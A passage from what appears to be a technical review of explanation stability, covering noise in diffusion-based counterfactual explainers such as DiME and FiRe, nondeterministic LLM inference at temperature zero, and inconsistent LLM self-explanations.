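If many lists of features fit equally well, an extra constraint can rule some of them out. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for vision models, require each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations. This keeps features from drifting into regions without data. Song and colleagues warn that such geometric constraints may sacrifice representational power for stability, but their comparison of seven designs doesn't include archetypal SAEs, so it doesn't show how much power these SAEs lose or how much stability they gain.

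Mutual feature regularisation takes a more direct approach by training several SAEs at once and rewarding them for learning similar features. Paulo and Belrose mention a 2024 study that improved TopK SAEs this way. Song and colleagues object that it treats the effect rather than the cause. The method also makes agreement between those SAEs poor evidence that the features are real, because the training would produce some agreement even if they were not. A fair test would train two groups separately, with different seeds, and compare SAEs across the groups.

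Another approach is to change the language model itself. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE and pushes the feature directions towards right angles to each other. When the directions overlap less, there are fewer ways to write the same activation, so the features are easier to identify. However, fine-tuning changes the model being explained. An auditor who wants to know what the original model does would still have to show that the fine-tuned one works in the same way, and similar performance on a set of tasks wouldn't be enough.

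## Random noise in diffusion-based counterfactuals

A diffusion-based counterfactual explainer mixes random noise into a photograph before changing it, so it can give a different result on every run. The noise lets the explainer make visible changes, such as adding a smile, but it also influences which change the user sees. A sparse autoencoder's features, by contrast, change only with retraining.

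### From a photograph to its counterfactual

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced the approach with their explainer DiME. They used it on classifiers that judge whether a face is smiling or young. DiME begins by adding noise to the photograph x:

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here ε is an image of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. At α_t = 0.9, the program multiplies the photograph by 0.95 and the noise by 0.32, then adds them. DiME uses only the first 60 of 200 noise levels, so the coarse structure of the face remains.

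The explainer then removes the noise one level at a time. For each noisy image, the diffusion model estimates the mean μ and the variance Σ of the slightly cleaner image that should come next. DiME moves the mean in the direction that the classifier's gradient indicates and adds a little fresh noise η_t:

z_{t−1} = μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t) · ∇L + √Σ(z_t) · η_t

The loss L is low if the classifier assigns the image to the target class and the image still resembles the original. Using this loss to steer image generation is called classifier guidance.

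The classifier learned from clean images, and when Jeanneret and colleagues applied it directly to noisy ones, only 19.7% of the decisions flipped, compared with 97.9% for DiME. At every noise level, DiME therefore removes all the noise to get a clean image, computes the gradient there, and uses it for the next small step on the noisy image. With 60 levels, this takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 uses of the diffusion model, which is consistent with the roughly 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report.

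Randomness enters DiME through the initial noise ε, the noise η_t at each guided step, and the repeated denoising that produces the clean images. Each clean image is one of many that could have come from the same noisy image. Averaging over several would give a steadier gradient, but Jeanneret and colleagues use one to save time and expect the errors to partly cancel over the steps. If the classifier's decision doesn't flip, DiME is rerun with more weight on the classifier, so an unfavorable noise sample can also lead to a stronger change.

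In a control experiment, adding noise to the images and removing it again without guidance towards the other class still flipped the classifier's decision for 8.6% of them.

### Fixed seeds, deterministic sampling and inversion

Some samplers add no noise during denoising. In DDIM, a widely used one, the diffusion model estimates the noise ε̂ in the current image, and subtracting it gives an estimate x̂ of the clean image. The next image is

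z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε̂

This removes η_t but leaves the initial noise. The same is true of rectified flow, which moves between noise and data along nearly straight paths. In *SCE-LITE-HQ*, Zeid and Bender (2026) prefer rectified flow to ordinary diffusion because a deterministic path makes the search more stable, but their explainer still starts by mixing the image's latent code with random noise.

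The initial noise alone can change the explanation. In the earlier hair-and-beard example, suppose one number describes the face, with −1 for dark hair and +1 for a beard, and faint stubble puts the person in the photograph at 0.2. A deterministic sampler maps every noisy value below zero to −1 and every one above zero to +1. The chance of a beard is then Φ(0.2 · √(α/(1 − α))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

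| α | Chance of a beard | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (little noise) | 98% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.5 (a lot of noise) | 58% | 49% |

Fixing the seed makes every run produce the same result at any noise level. With α = 0.9, a seed that gives ε = −1 always produces dark hair, and one that gives ε = 1 always produces a beard. But the result still depends on an arbitrary number unrelated to the classifier or the person.

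*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) sets the seed to 1265 in all its experiments. This helps others reproduce the results, but it doesn't show whether a different seed would have given the same explanations. Even with a fixed seed, a photograph may not get the same noise every time, because programs often set the seed once and then draw noise for one image after another. If the photograph's position in that order changes, so does its noise.

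Inversion replaces the random initial noise with noise computed from the photograph. It runs the deterministic steps in reverse, from the image to a noisy code, and denoising that code without guidance should return the original image. LeapFactual, the flow-based explainer in the section on latent spaces, works similarly. In the example, inversion would place the person with stubble above zero and give them a beard every time. This is less arbitrary than a fixed seed because the stubble determines the change. But someone at −0.01 would get dark hair and someone at 0.01 a beard, and neither would learn that the other change works too.

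### One score for diversity and inconsistency

Jeanneret and colleagues measured how much DiME's counterfactuals vary by running it five times on each image and comparing every pair of results. They used LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares how a neural network represents two images and is zero if the images are identical. DiME averaged 0.213, while DiVE, an older explainer, scored 0.044, or 0.086 in a variant, even though DiVE's loss explicitly rewards different explanations.

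They call this score diversity and treat higher values as better. A test of consistency across repeated runs could use the same score but treat lower values as better, which would rank DiME last instead of first. The score also includes counterfactuals that failed to flip the decision, so part of it may reflect the difference between successful and failed runs.

The same three researchers later developed ACE, described in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023). ACE also follows the classifier's gradient, but it noises and denoises the image at each step to filter out changes that no human would see. At the end, it restores the original pixels in regions that did not need to change. ACE scored 0.110 when only the noise varied between runs, and 0.1436 when the spacing of the denoising steps varied too.

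*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* attributes part of DiME's higher score to changes in regions that should stay the same, such as the background. LPIPS counts two images with the same added smile but different backgrounds as diverse, although they give the same explanation. It therefore overstates both the diversity and the inconsistency of the explanations.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* compares meaningful attributes instead of whole images. For each photograph, the researchers generated two counterfactuals, listed how much each one changed attributes such as hair colour or age, and calculated

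Diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two lists of changes. The score is 0 if both counterfactuals change the same attributes in the same proportions, and 100% if the changes are unrelated. For ACE, DiME and FastDiME (a faster version of DiME), the two counterfactuals probably differed only in their seeds, because the paper names rerunning with another seed as the only way to get variety from such methods.

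| What the classifier detects | ACE | DiME | FastDiME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 19.2% | 42.4% | 38.8% |
| Blond hair | 46.6% | 51.9% | 39.2% |
| Tumours in tissue samples | 18.6% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| Brightness of a square | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

For faces, a new seed often changes which attributes the explanation involves, not just the background. The figures in the last two rows are lower partly because the measure uses 40 attributes for faces but only two for tissue and four for squares, which leaves fewer ways for explanations to differ. Zeid and Bender reran the three methods on the smiling and blond-hair tasks and got averages within about one point of these, so the averages for faces seem fairly stable. For tissue, however, ACE scored 5.7% instead of 18.6%.

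On the squares, DiME's counterfactuals hardly differed between runs, but they were misleading. The classifier was supposed to judge the brightness of a small square, but it had learned to rely mainly on the brightness of the background. The counterfactuals scored zero on a measure of how often they changed the background when they should have.

New noise is also a poor way to search for a second explanation. The paper's own explainer, SCE, prevents its second counterfactual from repeating the changes in the first, and its diversity on the squares was 95.5%. When the researchers replaced this restriction with simple randomisation, diversity fell to 7.4%, although a second explanation existed.

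Five runs per image for DiME and two in the later comparison are too few to show how one person's explanations are distributed. An average of 42% could mean that most people get moderately different explanations, or that some always get the same one and others get something new each time. Reporting the spread for each image over perhaps twenty seeds would show which is the case.

### FiRe: a fixed noise level

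FiRe, a method from August 2026, has a name that could suggest it removes this variation. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, describe it as "fixed-noise refinement", but only the level of the noise is fixed. The program still draws the initial noise at random:

z = (1 − t) · x + t · ε, with t = 0.4

DiME lowers the noise level at each step, whereas FiRe stays at t = 0.4 and improves the same noisy image up to 15 times. Each round has four steps:

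1. FiRe finds the pixels that most affect the classifier's score for the target class, keeps the largest connected region, and widens it slightly. To get a steadier result, it averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image with small random changes.
2. It changes the noisy image inside this region and any region selected earlier, following the gradient of a loss that also penalises unnecessary changes.
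3. A separate network predicts the clean image in a single step.
4. FiRe copies the original pixels back outside the current region and stops if the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 0.85.

In the smile test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, FiRe flipped every decision and changed 1.71 other attributes on average. MaskDiME, the strongest recent competing method, changed 2.78, and DiME changed 3.72. FiRe was also about three times faster than MaskDiME, producing 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes. FiRe's images were also more realistic than those of the other methods when the task was to remove a pacemaker that the classifier used as a shortcut in chest X-rays.

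Keeping the noise level fixed accounts for only part of the improvement. In a version without masks, adaptive step sizes or early stopping, switching from falling noise levels to a fixed one lowered the FID from 31.5 to 19.1, while the full method reached 1.98. Tests on higher-resolution faces show that the choice of level also matters.

| Noise level t | Decisions flipped | Other attributes changed | FID (lower is better) |
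|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.3% | 3.16 | 5.37 |
| 0.4 | 99.9% | 1.22 | 1.98 |
| 0.6 | 99.9% | 1.78 | 8.14 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 2.20 | 12.6 |

Three of these levels flip nearly every decision but change different numbers of attributes. With the same classifier and photographs, using t = 0.8 would produce almost twice as many unrelated changes as using t = 0.4.

FiRe is probably more consistent between runs than DiME. It chooses its first region from the original photograph, before the initial noise has any effect, and most of the final image is original pixels. In the hair-and-beard example, it would probably select the same region each time, perhaps the hair, so the user might never see the beard.

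Zeng and colleagues' main results don't include a comparison across seeds, though their method is fast enough to make one quickly. Explaining 100 faces with ten seeds each would require 1,000 counterfactuals, which would take about six and a half minutes on their hardware. Testing consistency across retraining runs would take longer, because training the network that predicts clean images took 20.4 hours on four GPUs for CelebA.

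### Does a high sFID show mode collapse?

Oueslati and colleagues developed C-VCE, a concept-based explainer, in July 2026. Its denoising network contains a layer that predicts attributes such as "smiling" and "young". To make a counterfactual, the user changes one of these attributes and the network denoises the image with the new value. A mask limits the change to relevant regions. The method draws noise at the start and again at nearly every step.

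They compared it with L-DVCE, which steers a diffusion model with a classifier's gradients. At the chosen settings, C-VCE flipped slightly fewer decisions (97.9% against 99.8%) but changed the pixels about 31% less. They then strengthened L-DVCE's guidance to make it flip every decision. Its sFID rose from 11.65 to above 24, which they took to indicate mode collapse.

The score is a variant of FID, which describes real and generated images by the features that a neural network extracts from them. With μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of the features of real images, and μ′ and Σ′ for those of the counterfactuals,

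FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr( Σ + Σ′ − 2√(ΣΣ′) )

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out that FID favours explainers that barely change the image, since each counterfactual then nearly matches its own original. Split FID, or sFID, avoids this by dividing the photographs into two halves, comparing the counterfactuals of each half with the originals of the other, and averaging the two results. Oueslati and colleagues instead describe their sFID as a comparison of local windows within the images, so their figures may not be comparable with other published ones.

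Collapse does raise the score, because it makes the counterfactuals less varied than real images. But other faults raise it too. With a single feature, the formula becomes

FID = (m − m′)² + (s − s′)²

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation for real images, and m′ and s′ those for counterfactuals. Suppose real images have m = 0 and s = 1. A collapsed explainer that produces only the average image has m′ = 0 and s′ = 0, which gives a score of 1. An explainer that keeps all the variety but adds the same artefact to every image might have m′ = 1 and s′ = 1, and its score is also 1. An explainer whose images vary twice as much as real ones gets a score of 1 as well.

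Artefacts are a plausible cause. Oueslati and colleagues describe glowing teeth and unnatural white patches in L-DVCE's images when the guidance is strong. An sFID of 24 isn't a general threshold for collapse either. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison on higher-resolution faces, DiME had an sFID of 27.7 for smiles, which they don't interpret as collapse. The images and settings differ, so this doesn't rule out collapse in L-DVCE. Testing for it would require comparing L-DVCE's counterfactuals of different people to see whether they had become more alike or had all received the same white smile.

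C-VCE has a different problem, which repeated runs with different seeds would probably not reveal. When the task was to give women beards, L-DVCE flipped 75% of the classifier's decisions and C-VCE only 1%. Oueslati and colleagues explain that C-VCE suppresses the change because bearded women are rare in the training photographs, and they present this as respect for the data. But L-DVCE's result shows that the classifier does respond to such images, and an auditor using C-VCE would probably miss this.

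### Does noise destroy what a counterfactual should keep?

In causal inference, a counterfactual describes what would have happened to a particular individual if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same. To calculate it, researchers first infer the individual's unexplained details from what they observed, then change the cause and work out the new outcome with those details unchanged. They call these details exogenous noise. For a face, the details might include the shape of the nose or a scar.

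Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024), in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, argue that diffusion models are fundamentally unsuited to generating counterfactuals, because adding random noise discards details that a counterfactual has to preserve. They also say that diffusion violates the consistency assumption of causal inference, which is different from consistency between explanations. The assumption is that if the cause doesn't change, the outcome doesn't either. An explainer that is given a photograph of a smiling face and asked to make the face smile should therefore return the same photograph. In DiME's control experiment, 8.6% of the decisions flipped without any guidance, which shows how noise can break this rule.

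Inversion can address this objection because it computes the noise from the photograph. Wu and colleagues consider a similar method, Diff-SCM, which replaces random noise with noise predicted by the model. They object that it still builds the counterfactual from a noisy version of the original, in which the details are already lost. Their objection is right for random noise but too strong for inversion. An exact inversion gives every image a different code, so the sampler can still recover the scar. In practice, inversion is approximate because it takes a limited number of steps, so it may lose some fine detail.

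Wu and colleagues argue more convincingly elsewhere in the paper that even if the code contains all the details, it may mix them with the property that the explainer is supposed to change. Guidance towards a smile could then alter the nose, or traces of the old expression could remain. Inversion doesn't remove this entanglement. They also criticise the evidence for Diff-SCM, whose changes to images were so drastic that it was hard to tell whether individual details had survived. Their method competes with diffusion models, but this criticism doesn't depend on how well that method works.

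A counterfactual explanation only has to show a change that the classifier responds to. It doesn't have to meet the full causal standard of showing how this person would really have looked. Lost details still matter, because a user who sees a new smile, different earrings and a different background can't tell which of them changed the decision. Masks like FiRe's solve much of this problem by copying the original pixels outside the selected region. Inside the region, the new mouth still depends partly on the random noise, so a small scar on the lip could disappear in one run and remain in the next.

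## Explanations written by language models

If a language model had rejected Alice, the loan applicant from the first section, and someone asked it for its reasons, its answer would be a self-explanation, because the same model made the decision and wrote the explanation. A language model draws one token at a time, whereas a diffusion explainer draws random noise for a whole image. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a different draw early in the answer can lead to a different explanation.

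### A two-token example

Before each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the standard formula for turning these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T)

Here y_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which users can often set. A lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so by convention a temperature of zero means that the program always picks the token with the highest logit.

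Suppose Alice's explanation begins "The main problem is her". At T = 1, the next token is "low" with a probability of 60% and "short" with 40%. The token after "low" is "savings" (90%) or "income" (10%), and the token after "short" is "history", meaning credit history (80%), or "employment" (20%).

| First token | Second token | Probability of this reason |
|---|---|---|
| low | savings | 54% |
| low | income | 6% |
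| short | history | 32% |
| short | employment | 8% |

Two runs give different reasons 60% of the time. In about four-fifths of those cases, they differ in the first token. If both runs start with "low", they give different reasons only 18% of the time. Real explanations are much longer, but their early tokens also affect which reasons follow. Once the text contains "short history", it is likely to continue with details about how few accounts Alice has held, and it may leave out her savings.

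| Temperature | Chance of "low savings" | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 45% |
| 1 | 54% | 60% |
| 2 | 41% | 70% |

A temperature of zero removes the variation in theory, but it doesn't always produce the most probable explanation. If the probabilities after "low" were 52% for "savings" and 48% for "income", "low savings" would have an overall probability of 31%, slightly less than the 32% for "short history". The program would still choose "low savings" every time, because it picks the most probable token at each step.

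### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same text

In practice, the same prompt can produce different texts even at temperature zero. This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits when they add numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

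Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel. The operations that a language model uses to produce text don't depend on which core finishes first, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, therefore rejects the common theory that the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first.

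The main cause is the changing size of the batch, the group of requests from several users that a server processes together to save time. Batch size affects how the GPU divides up each sum. With a large batch, each core can do whole sums by itself, but with a small one the GPU may split a sum between several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of the additions. A user's explanation can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although none of their text enters the answer.

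The resulting differences are tiny, so at temperature zero they matter only when the top two tokens have almost the same logit. But this can happen at many points in a long answer. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, let it write 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random had at most about an 8% chance of being identical.

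All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so different wording doesn't always mean different content. But in Alice's case, a switch from "low" to "short" would change the reason.

To fix this, Thinking Machines rewrote the GPU programs (kernels) for the three operations that involve long sums, so that the order of the additions no longer depends on the batch. In attention, one of these operations, the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. The usual method might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, but into a different number of parts when the server is busier. The new kernel always uses parts of 256, which gives three full parts and one of 232.

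With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into optimisation, so the slowdown could probably be reduced further.

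Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presented a deterministic mode for SGLang, another program for running language models. In its normal mode, 50 trials produced 1 to 18 different outputs, depending on the test. The deterministic mode produced a single output in every test.

These remedies help only if whoever runs the model adopts them, and a new GPU or software version can still change the results. Like the fixed seed in a diffusion explainer, they can also hide how close the model came to giving a different explanation. If "low" scores higher than "short" by only a rounding error, a deterministic server will still give Alice "low" as the reason every time.

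Above temperature zero, rounding also slightly changes the probabilities from which the program draws. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that these changes are small for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and much larger for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This follows from the temperature formula. At T = 1, a small change d in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)·d, which is 0.25d at p = 0.5 but 0.01d at p = 0.99. The rounding effects were similar across models, so a model's text is more sensitive to rounding if the model often assigns intermediate probabilities to tokens or writes long answers.

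### Ten runs with supposedly deterministic settings

Before Thinking Machines published its explanation, Atil and colleagues had measured how much outputs vary at temperature zero. They tested five models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions from standard benchmarks, running every question ten times with a fixed seed. The table shows some of their results for prompts that included a few solved examples.

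| Model | Questions | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Logical deduction | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o | Humorous changes to band and film names | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | College mathematics | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | College mathematics | 89.0% | 76.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | College mathematics | 7.0% | 0.0% |

The variation affected whether answers were correct. On college mathematics, Mixtral got 75% of the questions right in at least one of the ten runs, but only 3% right in all ten.

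GPT-4o's result on the humorous names is the closest to an unstable self-explanation, since the answer almost always stayed the same while the text never did. But Atil and colleagues tested answers, not explanations, and their measure counts "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" as different texts, so the changes may have been trivial.

They also found that longer outputs were less stable, which is a problem for explanations because they are longer than single-letter answers. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of differing from a reference text, a 50-token answer would match the reference 95% of the time and a 500-token answer 61%.

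When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were identical, which fits the batch explanation. All five models are now old, so these percentages are little guide to how stable current services are. But the same cause will affect any service whose kernels depend on the batch.

### Stock answers after preference training

Repeated runs can also agree because the model has a stock answer. After a language model's initial training, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and this training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

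*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reduces variety because people tend to prefer familiar text, even when a less typical answer is just as good. It describes people's ratings as the sum of an answer's real quality and a bonus for typicality, which is α times the logarithm of its probability under the original model. Training maximises the rating, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model. For equally good answers, the ideal result of this training is

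p_new ∝ p_old^(1 + α/β)

This has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a lower temperature. If α/β were 4, the probability of "low savings" in Alice's example would rise from 54% to 93%, and the chance that two runs disagree would fall from 60% to 13%. The explanation would look far more reliable, although the decision and the evidence for it would not have changed.

The paper's remedy is to ask the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly.

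Using a different model may not produce a different answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) presents 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and finds that models repeat themselves and give answers similar to each other's. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most fell into two groups, one about a river and the other about a weaver.

Neither paper tested explanations of a model's own decisions, but the same problem could easily occur there. Insufficient credit history is a very common reason for rejecting a loan, and a model might give it to nearly every applicant it rejects. Rerunning the model for Alice wouldn't reveal this, as with a collapsed GAN. A tester could instead take applications that the model accepts, remove the savings from some and the credit history from others until it rejects them, and check whether the explanations change to match.

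Asking a model for five reasons with probabilities might reveal alternatives that a single answer leaves out. But those probabilities would at best describe which reasons the model tends to write, not how much each factor influenced the decision.

### Repeating the same request

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied the self-explanations of Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. In entity resolution, a model decides whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. Along with each decision, the model had to score the importance of every field or word and write a counterfactual.

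They repeated all experiments five times and report variation between runs of less than 5% of the mean for every measure. But as with LeapFactual's averages, overall scores can stay stable while individual explanations change.

In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), which studied a different task, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. Its overall success rate was always close to 96%, but for ten of the requirements, the number of valid test cases changed between runs. The paper also notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature. Teofili and colleagues say they set it to zero for all their models, so it's unclear what that setting meant for ChatGPT-5.

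Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, compared individual answers from identical runs, but these were not self-explanations. They had DeepSeek-V3 fill in a form of 44 questions about one published paper, and repeated this eight times. The average similarity between answers was 0.664 out of 1. It was 0.921 for the only purely factual question, which asked for the publication reference, 0.750 for descriptive questions, and 0.551 for questions that asked for reasons.

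Those reasons explained choices the paper's researchers had made and came from the paper's text. The results suggest that self-explanations might also vary more than factual answers, but one document and one model are weak evidence. The score measures overlap in topic, so two answers that use similar words can also score as similar when they disagree.

### Changing the prompt

Teofili and colleagues also compared explanations from three kinds of prompt. The first gave only instructions, the second asked the model to reason step by step, and the third added ten solved examples with explanations. For each pair of records, they ranked the fields by importance and calculated the rank correlation between prompts, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.

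For Claude and Llama, the correlation was often between 0 and 0.5. For ChatGPT-5, it averaged about 0.6, which means that about 80% of pairs of fields were in the same order under both prompts. People who used different prompts could thus easily reach different conclusions about which field mattered most.

These prompts differ in more than their wording, though. The solved examples show the model what an explanation should look like, and reasoning step by step may change how it reaches the decision. If it does, the explanation should change too. The results therefore probably overstate the effect of rewording the question. One could measure that effect by having the model decide once, saving its answer, and then asking for its reasons in several different ways.

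Teofili and colleagues measured the similarity of counterfactuals by comparing their words. The similarity was high in some cases but varied a lot. A high value can be misleading because a counterfactual repeats most of the original record. If a record has 50 words and two counterfactuals each replace a different one, they still share 48 words, even though one might change the brand and the other the price.

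The models' explanations were also inconsistent under a single prompt. A field's importance rating often had almost no correlation with the average rating of the words in it. The fields that a model changed in its counterfactual weren't always the ones it had rated as important. With the prompt that gave only instructions, the changed fields accounted for 73% of the total importance for ChatGPT-5, 43% for Claude and 6% for Llama.

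The figure for single words was never above 25%, but this is less of a contradiction because the importance is spread over many words. When the researchers asked the models how they had produced the scores and counterfactuals, different models described different procedures.

The paper's method, Ellmer, uses such explanations without relying on them. It collects the most important features from all three prompts and keeps those that appear most often. A conventional explainer then changes only these features and checks whether the decision changes. The results are about as good as those of conventional explainers alone, at as little as a tenth of the cost. Unreliable self-explanations can still do harm, because if none of the prompts brings up a feature that matters, Ellmer will probably never test it.

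### Changing the framing

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether irrelevant wording can change what models report about themselves. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were given an impossible task: submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the model had to rate its own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats these ratings purely as outputs, with no assumption about feelings.

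In one condition, the model could also use a tool described as resetting its "internal processing state" and relieving strain. In the control condition, it had a neutral tool for checking the system's status. Neither tool had any effect on the task. The table shows the average change in the rating between using the tool and the next action.

| Model | After the "reset" tool | After the neutral tool |
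|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Part of this drop may have happened without the reset tool. The tool's description included advice to use it when noticing elevated strain. If the models did so when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings would tend to fall afterwards anyway. The neutral tool doesn't fully control for this because it came with no such advice.

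Comparing whole sessions avoids the problem. From the first ten actions to the later part of the session, Grok's average rating rose by 2.78 points with the neutral tool and by 1.26 with the reset tool. The other three models' average ratings also rose less with the reset tool, although the difference was small for Gemini (0.75 with the neutral tool, 0.62 with the reset).

Szeider then told the models to ignore the tool's language and judge only by the results of the task. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the tool. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

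The ratings may simply follow what the text suggests, or the description may change something inside the model that the ratings then accurately reflect, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. Szeider points out that in both cases the ratings are a poor guide to progress on the task.

The whole experiment ran at temperature zero, but it didn't test whether a model gives the same reason for a decision when someone repeats or rewords the request. It does show a limit of such tests, because a model could give the same ratings every time someone reran the session with the reset tool, and those ratings would still depend on an irrelevant description.

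### Testing faithfulness when outputs vary

Many tests of faithfulness remove the part of the input that an explanation names and check whether the decision changes. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests are unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because of non-determinism. According to the paper, the tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This assumption is hard to apply when a single model can give different outputs for the same input.

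Suppose a language model rejects Alice's application in 90% of runs and accepts it in the other 10%. A tester runs it once with her savings and once without them. Even if the savings have no influence, the two decisions will differ 18% of the time. The tester might then conclude that an explanation mentioning savings is faithful, or that one omitting them is unfaithful.

Repeating the test solves much of this problem. If the model accepts Alice in 10% of 100 runs with her savings listed and in 40% of 100 runs without them, the savings clearly matter. The assumption about reasoning can also refer to the probability of each decision instead of a single output. Non-determinism therefore makes these tests require more runs but doesn't invalidate them. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly advise against treating a single run as definitive evidence.

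The explanation also needs to be generated several times. If the model names Alice's savings in half of the runs and her credit history in the rest, a test of one explanation covers only half of what users would see. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that self-explanations can vary between runs, but one of the two works they cite for this, by Atil and colleagues, tested multiple-choice answers rather than explanations.

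Their other objections are harder to answer with more runs. Removing a comma can change a model's output, so a tester who deletes a phrase and sees the output change can't be sure that the phrase's meaning was the cause. A model may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the input. Some models still assign a sentiment to a review stripped of every word that expresses one.

### LatentExplainer: using disagreement as a warning

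Variation between runs can also be useful. *LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to describe what the latent coordinates of an image generator do. For a VAE, the method moves one coordinate from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.5 while holding the others fixed, which gives a row of five images. It then asks GPT-4o for the pattern of change, such as a face getting older.

LatentExplainer generates several descriptions of a coordinate at a temperature of 1 and calculates their average similarity. If the average is at least 0.2617, it returns the description most similar to the others. Otherwise it returns "No clear explanation", on the assumption that the coordinate has no clear meaning.

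Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold that best matched human judgements across all their datasets. Three annotators looked at the images, and a coordinate counted as explainable if at least two of them saw a clear pattern. Zhu and colleagues evaluated the method on the same datasets, so it might do somewhat worse on new ones.

The agreement step usually brought the descriptions closer to those written by people. For a VAE trained on celebrity faces, it raised the score for shared phrases from 21.95 to 29.93, but for the same type of VAE on images of simple shapes, the score fell from 17.16 to 12.55.

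Agreement is a less reliable guide when a coordinate is entangled. Suppose a coordinate changes both age and smile, and five of ten descriptions mention wrinkles while the other five mention the smile. If the similarity is 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between them, the average similarity is 0.46, well above the threshold. LatentExplainer would then return a description of one change and omit the other, and a new set of samples could reverse the choice.

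The method can also accept a stock answer. If GPT-4o tends to describe any unclear change in a face as a change in lighting, its descriptions will agree and pass the test regardless of what the coordinate changes.

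## Measures of explanation stability

LatentExplainer's threshold of 0.2617 makes sense only for the similarity score that Zhu and colleagues used. With another score, the same descriptions might count as disagreeing. Tests of stability generally have this problem, because their results depend on how the tester compares two explanations, and researchers haven't agreed on a standard method.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 papers that proposed automatic ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They distinguish continuity, which means that similar inputs get similar explanations, from consistency, which means that the same input gets the same explanation each time. These correspond roughly to neighbour stability and repeat-run consistency. The main groups are:

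| Group of measures | What the tester changes | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood continuity | The input, slightly | 19 |
| Adversarial input resilience | The input, in a deliberate attempt to manipulate the explanation or the prediction | 10 |
| Setup consistency | Nothing except the explainer's randomness | 11 |
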